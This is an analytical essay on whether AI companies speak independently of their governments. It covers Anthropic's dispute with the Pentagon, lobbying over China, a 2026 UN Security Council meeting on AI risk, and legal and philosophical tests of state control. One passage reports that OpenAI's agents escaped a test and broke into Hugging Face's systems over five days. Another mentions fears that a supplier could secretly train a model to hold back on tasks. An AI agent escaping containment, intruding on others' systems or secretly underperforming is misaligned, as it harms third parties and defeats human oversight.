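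In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It now argued only that it could not trust the company, citing as evidence Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

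The Washington court ruled the opposite way, two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the May hearing, Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, had seemed inclined to defer to Hegseth, while Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, attacked his decision (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

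Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier selling the military an essential system while keeping control over some lawful uses of it, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

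That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, so the remaining danger is that it might secretly train the model beforehand to hold back on some tasks. The department and its cloud providers test every new model before use, although they could miss something subtle. Any supplier whose staff have views about weapons poses the same danger, but Hegseth designated only Anthropic, the one that had argued with him in public.

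On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

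### How companies use the rivalry with China

American AI companies also steer the government, often by pointing to China. In March 2025 OpenAI responded to the White House's planned AI strategy by asking for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted work, warning that Chinese developers would otherwise gain the advantage. In October 2025 it asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, citing how much faster China was adding electricity supply.

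The argument has had mixed success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

American companies use the rivalry with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic has argued that the United States should sell China fewer advanced chips, to preserve the American lead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that the restrictions mainly help its Chinese competitor Huawei. Trump moved towards Nvidia's position in December 2025, when he said the company could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Each company's version of the national interest fits its own business, so neither can simply be repeating the government's position.

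The US government sometimes adopts a company's complaint. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers, in breach of the better model's terms of use. In June, NSPM-11 directed agencies to help willing companies defend themselves against "malicious distillation attacks". By July, the government was making the same accusation against Moonshot AI. If American officials and Anthropic made this accusation together in a mixed forum, an observer might conclude that Anthropic was copying the government, though the companies complained first.

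When AI companies tell Congress that the lead in AI decides whether the United States or China is more powerful, officials can argue that this lead is too important to leave to private firms. Trump and Hegseth said much the same about Anthropic when they insisted that elected leaders, not technology executives, must decide how the military fights. A company that has asked for public support as a national asset will also find it harder to convince foreign delegates that it speaks only for itself.

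### How well American institutions protected Anthropic

Courts gave Anthropic its most useful protection. Lin blocked the main measures 17 days after the company sued, when they had been in force for less than a month. Neither Didi nor the founders of Manus had any comparable way to stop the Chinese government. But judges deferred to the US government when it invoked war. In April, the Washington court refused emergency relief after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of the military in an active conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that ruling and Anthropic's later defeat.

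Courts also have less power over export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review, so a company has few grounds to challenge a letter like Lutnick's. Anthropic got the ban on its models lifted by working with the government.

Congress helped the company mainly through Section 3252, a law it had passed 16 years earlier. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier only if milder measures are not reasonably available, and he must explain the decision to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any milder measures he had considered, and the government later conceded procedural errors. But Congress also passed the 2018 supply-chain law that the Washington court used to uphold the designation.

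Elections let a company support the government's opponents. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a political group that favours AI regulation. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had backed a rival group with more than 100 million dollars. No Chinese company could openly pay for a campaign against its government's AI policy. But political activity can also make a company a target. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the administration disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had backed regulation.

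Anthropic's statements to the press also both hurt and helped it. Michael's memorandum cited them as evidence that the company was hostile, which made its punishment worse. Lin then concluded from those same passages of the memorandum that the government had retaliated against protected speech. This may be the most valuable part of her ruling for a corporate seat, because it gives an American company a constitutional claim if officials punish it for contradicting Washington at an international meeting.

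Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington included 149 former judges, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and OpenAI and Google staff acting in a personal capacity. After the September ruling, CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, expressed concern in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026). It would be very hard to organise such public support for a Chinese company in a dispute with the defence ministry.

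These protections let Anthropic keep its two restrictions and go on criticising the government, but they did not save its defence work. Associations of government contractors told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and some of those members will presumably avoid a dispute like Anthropic's. Anthropic could afford to fight in two federal courts at once, but a start-up with one large government customer would probably accept the contract terms.

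## Whether companies say what their governments say

Washington and Beijing can both put pressure on their AI companies, but in a mixed forum the pressure matters only if it changes what the companies say there. One way to check is to compare a company's statement with its home government's position on the same question. The comparison works best when both statements come from the same event, because governments change their positions over time and executives adjust what they say to their audience.

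In the table below, *agreeing* means a company and its home state took the same side, *departing* means they took different sides, and *silent* means the company said nothing. Where a government gave no public answer at the time, the table uses its earlier policy.

| Occasion | Question | Company's position | Home state's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, September 2026 | Should countries set common standards for advanced AI? | OpenAI: yes | United States: no new global governance | Departing |
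| | | Anthropic: yes | United States: as above | Departing |
| | | Hugging Face: yes, for monitoring and disclosing incidents | United States: as above | Departing |
| | | DeepSeek and Moonshot: no speech | China: yes, with the UN in the lead | Silent |
| G7 lunch at Évian, June 2026 | Who should lead on standards? | Google DeepMind: the United States | United States: wants the world to adopt American standards | Agreeing |
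| OpenAI press briefing, May 2026 | Should there be a global AI body that includes China? | OpenAI: yes, under American leadership | United States: officials had signalled that they would reject worldwide governance | Departing |

### The Security Council meeting

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists four briefers: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging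 Face. The companies could speak but had no vote.

ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump had already told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the message in the Council. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He accepted that countries would talk about AI, but said the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation).

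Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for much of what Kratsios had warned against. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he called for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of advanced models, a fast, accurate system for reporting incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new threats. Altman added that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

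According to Xinhua, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said countries should start with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted them to develop ways to assess advanced models and verify each other's promises. His third proposal was that they agree on common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for reporting incidents that affect global security to each other.

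Clément Delangue of Hugging Face had a more personal reason to want reporting rules, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into his company's systems. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Delangue asked for stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing such incidents. Among other things, he suggested making companies share full agent traces, the complete records of what an AI agent did. But he also told the Council that fear and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions about AI, which was closer to Kratsios' tone than to Amodei's.

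The three American companies therefore did not share a single position. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that they keep closed, while Delangue argued that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely closed. He thought the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed wider use of open-source tools, which anyone can download and change.

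China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's report of his speech, he called for developing countries to have a stronger voice and for countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards. He encouraged open-source development and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides. He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that he warned of "digital hegemony" and that China wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight.

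On common standards, then, the three American executives were closer to Beijing than to Washington, but their agreement with Beijing had limits. Altman wanted governments "accountable to the people they serve" to make the decisions (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026), a description that suits elected governments better than a one-party state. He and Amodei had also supported American leadership at Évian in June, and a US-led group of democracies is the sort of small circle that Fu criticised.

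The executives also disagreed with Washington less than the headlines suggested. Kratsios objected to a new governing structure, but countries can adopt the same tests for AI models without creating one. The US government was already moving toward the companies' position on incidents. Before Xi Jinping's state visit that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Amodei and the administration seem to have differed more over how many countries should take part than over whether to notify anyone. Bengio went further than the executives and called for licensing of the most advanced AI, which the US executive order of June had ruled out.

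Altman's and Amodei's statements should still be marked as "departing" from the US government's position. Borenstein and Peltz report that both men wanted countries to set safeguards through the Security Council, a role Kratsios refused to give the Council.

The companies' testimony also helped governments that disagreed with Washington. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the technology leaders had said they could not be left to prevent disaster alone. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. He promised that Britain would put the control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. A British minister could make that case more persuasively after the heads of two leading American companies had made it, so the companies' right to speak probably weakened the American position in this debate.

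On the need for the Council to act, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, was closer to Altman than Kratsios was. Brown said that the Council could not wait for a collapse before it organised a common defence, and he warned against both too much regulation and too little. Counting speakers alone would have given the opposite impression, because the United States had its delegate and three company heads, while Liberia, a Council member, had only Brown.

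### Whether DeepSeek and Moonshot spoke

The Council nearly heard from Chinese companies too. On 22 September, Reuters reported that DeepSeek would address the meeting, citing two people familiar with the plans. One of them said that Moonshot and several other Chinese companies were also invited, but warned that the plans could change at the last minute. That person did not expect DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to attend. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had answered Reuters' questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*).

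On the day of the meeting, Chinese media still expected both countries' companies to attend. 红星新闻 reported in its headline, *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), that AI giants from China and the United States had been invited. Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts who welcomed the news. One said it might reflect a broader recognition that governing AI requires all the major technology players, including China's.

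Neither company appears to have spoken, judging by accounts written during and after the meeting. Xinhua's Chinese-language report names the same four invited speakers as Stanciuc. Reuters, which had first reported the invitations, counted executives from three companies. The Xinhua report is the strongest evidence, because China's state news agency is very unlikely to have left out a Chinese company that had addressed the Security Council. None of these reports explains what happened to the invitations.

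The United States therefore had both its government and its companies at the meeting, while China had only its government. France, which chaired the meeting, would also have had both if Hugging Face counted as French because of its founders. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted companies to have a smaller role in future, and told the Council that dialogue on AI should be intergovernmental and that each state should decide its own controls.

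### Proposals for American leadership

Four months before the Council met, OpenAI said it would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. Its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters this in Washington on 13 May, hours before Trump's talks with Xi began in Beijing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and has China as a member. He said it could be built by connecting the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries were creating.

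Lehane's plan called for the administration to lead an institution for worldwide AI governance, an approach White House officials had already indicated they would reject. OpenAI also wanted the government to require tests of the most advanced models, while the administration was preparing an order based on voluntary review. The two sides were closer on talking to China, since American officials had said before the trip that they would explore a regular channel for discussing AI with Beijing.

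More than a dozen business leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, had travelled to Beijing with Trump, but they had no seats of their own. On the same day that Huang was accompanying the president, an executive of another American company was promoting a plan that the president's staff had signalled they would refuse.

Five weeks later, at the Évian lunch, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Altman told them not to cede their responsibilities to AI labs like his. Brookings, which quotes all three, records no reply from Trump. But his administration already aimed to spread American standards around the world through its export plan, and a U.S.-led standards body would help it do that.

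An AI standards body could have considerable power over countries outside it. Brookings gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted in the financial markets. If an AI standards body could enforce its standards in a similar way, whoever led it would influence states that had never had a seat on it.

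Hassabis made his proposal with the British prime minister at the same table. If Google DeepMind counts as British, the company was asking a foreign government to lead, which is odder than agreeing with its own. The simplest explanation is commercial, since Google would gain from uniform rules and an American-led body would probably know American products best.

In New York, Altman and Amodei instead asked the Council to keep the power of AI from ending up in one company or one country, according to Borenstein and Peltz, and the reports of their speeches do not mention American leadership. The two positions are compatible, since a country can chair a standards body without controlling the technology. But "American leadership" is easier to say to G7 leaders than to China and Russia. Amodei may also have felt freer to speak in September, after the export ban on his company's models had ended.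 One speech is therefore weak evidence of what a company wants, even when it clearly differs from what the government said.

### Agreement without instruction

At the Council, Delangue and Fu both argued for open source. Delangue runs an American company whose main business is a library of open models, so his own interest is enough to explain his position. Self-interest could also explain the same argument from a Chinese company that publishes its models openly, as DeepSeek does. But if a Chinese executive had given Delangue's speech, critics would probably have taken it as proof that Beijing had written it.

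Governments also agree without taking instructions from each other. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls on AI, and the United States rejected global governance, but this similarity doesn't show that either was speaking for the other.

A government's instruction is easiest to detect when following it would hurt the company. If Google supported a rule that Washington wanted but that would hurt Google's sales, copying would be a better explanation than shared interest. None of the statements compared here provides such evidence, because each suited the business of the company that made it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all benefit from uniform international standards, and they can afford elaborate tests more easily than small rivals can. Only Google's position matched its government's policy.

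### Dissent that helps the home state

A company's seat may still be useful to its government when the two disagree in public. The US government can reject global rules and still gain if American companies persuade other countries to use American tests. Lehane's plan shows how the trust a company earns by dissenting could benefit Washington. The network of institutes he described would have begun with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so other countries would probably have started from American methods.

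Nothing in the reports suggests that the companies and the White House planned this. Such a plan would have been risky, because Miliband and others immediately used the executives' testimony against the American position. Trump would also have had to accept the embarrassment of the heads of two leading American companies contradicting him a day after his speech.

The companies may have risked little by asking for global rules. As long as Washington blocks such rules, an executive can call for them, appear responsible and carry on as before. ABC News notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their leaders first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". In the Council, both executives answered such doubts by promising to slow down when safety required it, whatever competitors did. Bengio was not satisfied, and told the ambassadors "They can" in response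 to the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could.

Some evidence suggests that the dissent was sincere. All three companies signed the Paris Call less than seven weeks later, again without their government. Amodei also took a risk by speaking against the administration's position. He did so two days before a federal appeals court ruled on his company's dispute with the Pentagon, and less than three months after the Commerce Department had lifted its export ban.

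In two earlier cases, American companies backed an international initiative before Washington did. Microsoft, Google and Facebook supported the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a 2018 French declaration separate from the 2026 AI text. In 2019 several American platforms joined the Christchurch Call, which France and New Zealand launched to keep terrorist content off the internet after a gunman streamed his attack on two mosques. The first Trump administration stayed out of both, and the United States joined them in 2021, under President Biden.

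The companies cannot have been copying the later administration, because it had not yet been elected. Still, their participation kept Americans involved in both initiatives until US policy changed. Companies that defy one administration may unintentionally help the next in this way. Conversely, a company that agrees with its government today may appear to defy it after an election without having changed its own view.

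### Silence

There are no statements from Chinese companies to compare with their government's. A state with enough power over a company may not need to tell it what to say, because it can keep the company from speaking at all. Beijing limits its companies' contacts abroad, so it is reasonable to suspect in general that it keeps them silent, but no report connects those limits with the Security Council meeting.

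The Global Times article is weak evidence that China had no settled policy of keeping the companies away. The state-run paper treated their expected appearance as a credit to China, which it probably would not have done if officials had already decided against their attending. But its staff may not have known of such a decision, or officials could have changed their minds later that day.

Beijing also loses something when its companies stay silent. Altman and Amodei gave the Council technical reasons for common standards, while Fu had to make China's case without a Chinese engineer to support it. If DeepSeek had explained how it tests its own models, delegates could have judged whether Chinese methods were good enough to share. They could also have noticed any difference between the company's answer and the ambassador's, and some governments may care more about avoiding that than about having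 a second speaker.

The American companies Google, Meta and xAI also did not address the Council, and critics of American dominance are unlikely to blame the White House for that. These critics would need a reason beyond nationality to treat a Chinese company's silence differently. The documented travel limits are such a reason, but they justify only a suspicion that the government caused any particular absence.

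### How little the sample can prove

The comparison covers four American companies and two Chinese ones that were absent. The Council meeting was the only time companies and their government spoke on record about the same question on the same day. Three speeches can establish little about the copying rate *q*, as a short calculation shows.

A company can differ from its home state's position only when it is not copying that position, so if its copying rate is *q*, the chance that it differs is at most 1 − *q*. If three companies have the same copying rate and act independently, the chance that all three differ is at most (1 − *q*)³. When *q* is 0.63, this maximum is about 5 per cent, the threshold at which researchers often reject a hypothesis. The three speeches are therefore strong evidence only against copying rates above roughly 63 per cent.

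Even that overstates the evidence, because the speeches were not independent. Altman had publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down earlier that month, and both spoke on the same subject at the same meeting. If the three departures count as a single observation, the same threshold excludes only values of *q* above 0.95. There is no speech to observe from the Chinese companies, so their *q* could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

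Safety standards were also a relatively easy subject for dissent, because asking for them makes a company look responsible and the administration had no obvious way to stop an executive from doing so. A debate about chip exports to China or military use of AI might have produced more obedience, or more conflict. The record also covers only public speech, not any help that companies give their government in private.

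The choice of speakers also matters. France had called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that the international community "must now regulate AI". The executives who spoke for OpenAI and Anthropic had already called for a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had opposed that call, according to Stanciuc. If he had taken one of the three corporate places, the meeting would probably have included an American company that agreed with Kratsios.

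## Whether a company's seat can be independent of its home state

Whether Anthropic is independent of Washington depends on the standard of independence. Dario Amodei contradicted his government at the Security Council, which shows independence if the standard is whether a company can publicly disagree with its home state. But Washington had taken the company's best models off the market in June and could do so again, so Anthropic is not independent if the standard is freedom from government control.

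### Conduct and exposure

Under the *conduct standard*, a company is independent if it makes its own decisions in practice. The evidence comes from comparing what the company has said, signed and refused with what its government wanted. In the voting example, a company meets this standard if its copying rate *q* is low.

By the *exposure standard*, a company is dependent if its state could overrule it at will, even if the state never does. The idea comes from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom as *non-domination*. According to *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016), a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has "a power of arbitrary interference" in it. Someone can interfere by removing an option, penalizing it or deceiving the person about it. Pettit writes mainly about citizens and peoples, but he accepts that one corporate body can dominate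 another, so the idea also fits a company and its government.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of slaves whose master is kind and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to please the master would become freer still. Pettit and those who follow him reject that conclusion. A company that avoids the subjects it has learned annoy officials is in a milder version of the same position. It may never receive an order, and it will look independent on every subject it does discuss.

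Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon show how far the two standards can diverge. Fried notes in *Who Governs the Machine* that in July 2025 the Pentagon accepted the company's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic was then doing well by the conduct standard. But both laws that Pete Hegseth used against it seven months later were already in force, so the company was just as exposed in July, before the government's wishes changed.

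A government power can also influence companies it has never been used against. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution, quoted by GZERO Media (2026), thought the dispute could make other technology companies more cautious about working with the government. He warned that if a company took a wrong step, officials could partly nationalise it or "burn it to the ground" with a supply-chain designation.

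Every company is subject to some state's law, so every company would fail the exposure standard if it were a yes-or-no test. Pettit's theory avoids this result because non-domination comes in degrees and only *arbitrary* power dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views of what "arbitrary" means. On the procedural view, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. On the democratic view, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. The procedural view suits a mixed forum better, since foreign delegates can study another government's rules but have no share in controlling that government.

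Courts have given Anthropic some protection when it criticises officials, but they can do little about an export letter. Chinese companies are more exposed to government pressure in both areas, because the rules on exit bans are vague and no AI company is known to have overturned one in court.

The exposure standard is the better guide to admitting permanent members, because a seat may last for years and delegates can read a statute more easily than they can guess what the next administration will want. Critics, perhaps beginning with William Paley in 1785, have objected that non-domination is just an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, a forum should consider how likely a government is to intervene and ignore powers it will almost certainly never use. That seems sensible when delegates are weighing a single speech.

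Neither standard implies that a company should be beyond the reach of every government. Pettit's ideal also requires that no multinational corporation dominate a people. A company that no state could overrule would fully meet the exposure standard, but small countries might reasonably fear it more than one that the United States or China could restrain.

### When the law treats a company as the state

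International law has its own tests for deciding when a company's act counts as an act of state. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the main ones in its Articles on State Responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments use them widely. Three of them matter here:

- **Article 4** covers organs of the state, such as ministries and courts.
- **Article 5** covers bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", for as long as they are using that power. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when its officers arrest someone, but not when it sells tickets.
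- **Article 8** covers people or groups who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct in question.

In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice considered how much control a state must have over a group for the group's acts to be attributed to the state. The United States had funded and supported the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the particular operations in which the contras broke the law, not just that the contras generally depended on American help.

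In the Tadić case, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" and saw no reason why the threshold should always be high. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was answering a different legal question.

Trade law has a separate test. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on subsidies apply to "a government or any public body", and to a private body if a government entrusts it with a task or directs it to act. In DS379, a dispute between China and the United States, a WTO panel decided that any entity under government control was a public body. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in March 2011. It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority, and that a majority government shareholding does not prove this. Many formal signs of control, together with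 evidence that the government has actually used that control, may justify inferring that an entity has such authority.

China had argued for this narrower definition, which makes its state-owned companies harder to treat as part of the state. The United States had wanted state control to be enough to treat a company that way. In a debate about corporate seats, critics of Chinese companies would probably prefer the American definition, and the companies could cite the Appellate Body in reply.

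The table applies the tests to Anthropic and ZTE, which both have seats on the AI for Good Global Commission.

| Test | Anthropic | ZTE |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: is it an organ of the state? | No | No |
| Article 5: has the law given it governmental authority? | No. Selling AI to agencies gives it no public powers | None known. The state's reported 51 per cent share does not settle the matter |
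| Article 8, with effective control: did the state direct this particular act? | No sign of it at the Security Council, where the company opposed US policy | No public evidence |
| WTO: is it a public body? | No | Not on ownership alone. Proof that the state uses its control to govern through the company could change the answer |

China's National Intelligence Law does not obviously change the results for ZTE. A duty to help intelligence officers is not a grant of governmental authority, so the law does not by itself bring the company under Article 5. But if an officer told a ZTE executive to report what other delegates had said in private, and the executive did so, Article 8 would probably make the report an act of the Chinese state.

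By choosing one of these tests, a forum would also choose when to apply it. The WTO test classifies the entity. Under a 2019 Appellate Body ruling, which Third World Network quotes, everything a public body does in the relevant field is directly attributable to its state, and investigators need not link each act to a government function. A forum using this test could therefore settle a company's status when admitting it. The Commission's articles apply to particular conduct, so members would have to examine each speech or vote, usually without access to the evidence they needed.

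### Why a company can be legally separate and politically loyal

Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible only for an act that breaches one of its international obligations, and arguing for a weak safety standard normally breaches none. If an executive read out a ministry's text word for word, lawyers could attribute the speech to the state under Article 8, but the state would normally not have breached any obligation.

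The legal tests also do not cover a company that anticipates what its government wants. A company waiting for an export licence can often guess what the ministry wants it to say. If it says this without being instructed or controlled, the ministry gains as much as if it had given an order. The contras depended on Washington far more than such a company does, and the court in the Nicaragua case still found that too little to attribute their conduct to the United States.

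There are good reasons for such strictness. If dependence were enough, a state could be liable for most of what its contractors did. The WTO Appellate Body warned that a broad definition would let investigators treat "entities with any connection to government" as public bodies, and it refused to assume that governments hide behind private companies. A forum can accept weaker evidence than a court, because refusing a company a seat is not a finding of guilt. But it should not ban companies for having any government connection at all, because that would exclude most of the leading American developers, which have signed agreements with the Pentagon.

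Article 11 of the Commission's text may be more useful to a forum. It attributes conduct to a state that "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own, whoever started it. If American officials presented a company's proposal as the position of the United States, other delegations could count the company and the United States as one voice on that proposal without proving that either had instructed the other.

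### Are companies powers, instruments or partners?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, credits companies with the most independence. He argued in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021) that a handful of technology companies had become strong enough to take control of societies, economies and even national security from states. He calls the result a *technopolar* world, in which companies are centres of power alongside states.

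Bremmer gives his best example in a May 2025 essay for GZERO Media, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian ships, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

If Bremmer's original argument is right, companies should often disagree with their home states and win when the matter is important to them. The speeches at the Security Council fit the first prediction, but other cases count against the second. A single letter from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market, and Beijing made Meta give up Manus. Daugirdas adds that China's 2021 crackdown on digital platforms cut the market value of its technology companies by a trillion dollars. She argues that corporations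 are not the new sovereigns, because they can take part in global governance only when states let them in, and states can change their minds. Pettit makes a similar point about people in *The instability of freedom as noninterference*, where he argues that an open door does not make them free if "powerful doorkeepers" can close it.

Bremmer has since narrowed his claim. His 2025 essay describes China as tightly controlled by the state and only the United States as increasingly technopolar. It says some technology leaders there are trying to capture the government instead of escaping it. His main example was Musk, who had spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies. Within weeks of the essay, Musk had left the government and quarrelled with Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts. Where capture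 succeeds, the home state may use its seat to speak for the company, whereas critics of corporate seats usually fear that the company will speak for the state.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman treat companies more as instruments. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they study the networks that carry the world's money and information. These networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections, and many of the hubs are under American jurisdiction. A state with legal power over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use that power, can collect the information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut off its adversaries (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

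What the networks' founders wanted made little difference. Many were libertarians who wanted to escape political oversight, according to *Weaponized Plumbing*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of Farrell and Newman's later book. In *Choke Points*, Farrell and Newman (2020) quote Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, on why the US government had made technology companies help with surveillance: "This is a home game for us".

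On this account, a company's seat will serve its home state whenever the state cares enough, whatever the executives believe. The June export ban fits this prediction, but legal power over a company's servers did not determine what Altman said in New York. The theory explains what a state can extract from a company or stop it from selling, but it explains much less about the company's speeches. It also fits openly released models poorly, because Beijing cannot switch off a model such as DeepSeek's once foreigners have downloaded it.

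Swati Srivastava, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues in *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* (2022) that the relationship between states and private bodies is closer to partnership. She writes that the two have long exercised sovereign power together, sometimes by contract and sometimes through shared institutions or informal ties. Her cases include the English East India Company, the security firm Blackwater and the International Chamber of Commerce, a branch of which proposed the all-American slate that Carr criticised.

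Other work supports the idea that states and technology companies need each other. Bradford (2026) observes in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order* that these companies pursue their own profits but have also become central to their governments' economic and security plans, so governments hesitate to restrain them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

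If a company and its home government depend on each other, they should bargain. The company should get its way when the government cannot easily replace it, and give way when it needs something only the government can grant. Events in 2026 largely fit this pattern. The National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk, yet Anthropic still needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell its newest models. Chinese officials seem to have softened their draft export rules after companies objected.

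Almost any outcome fits the mutual dependence account, because agreement can be read as partnership and a quarrel as bargaining. To make a real prediction, a researcher would have to say before a dispute which side could replace the other more easily, and therefore which side would yield. Despite this weakness, mutual dependence describes the American and Chinese cases better than the other two accounts, provided that it does not imply equality. Both states have more bargaining power than their companies, and China's advantage is much larger.

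### Offices, investors and incorporation abroad

Pettit's theory describes two ways to weaken a master: limit the master's power, or make the other party less dependent. A company can seldom limit its home state's power on its own. It can try to become less dependent by moving abroad, but such moves have a poor record.

Registering abroad does very little to make a company independent of its home state. The parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are registered in the Cayman Islands, but Beijing has disciplined all three. Moving to Singapore did not protect Manus from Beijing either.

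Foreign offices have a similar limit if the parent company stays at home. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. He said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. By his account, Microsoft met the conduct standard but failed the exposure standard.

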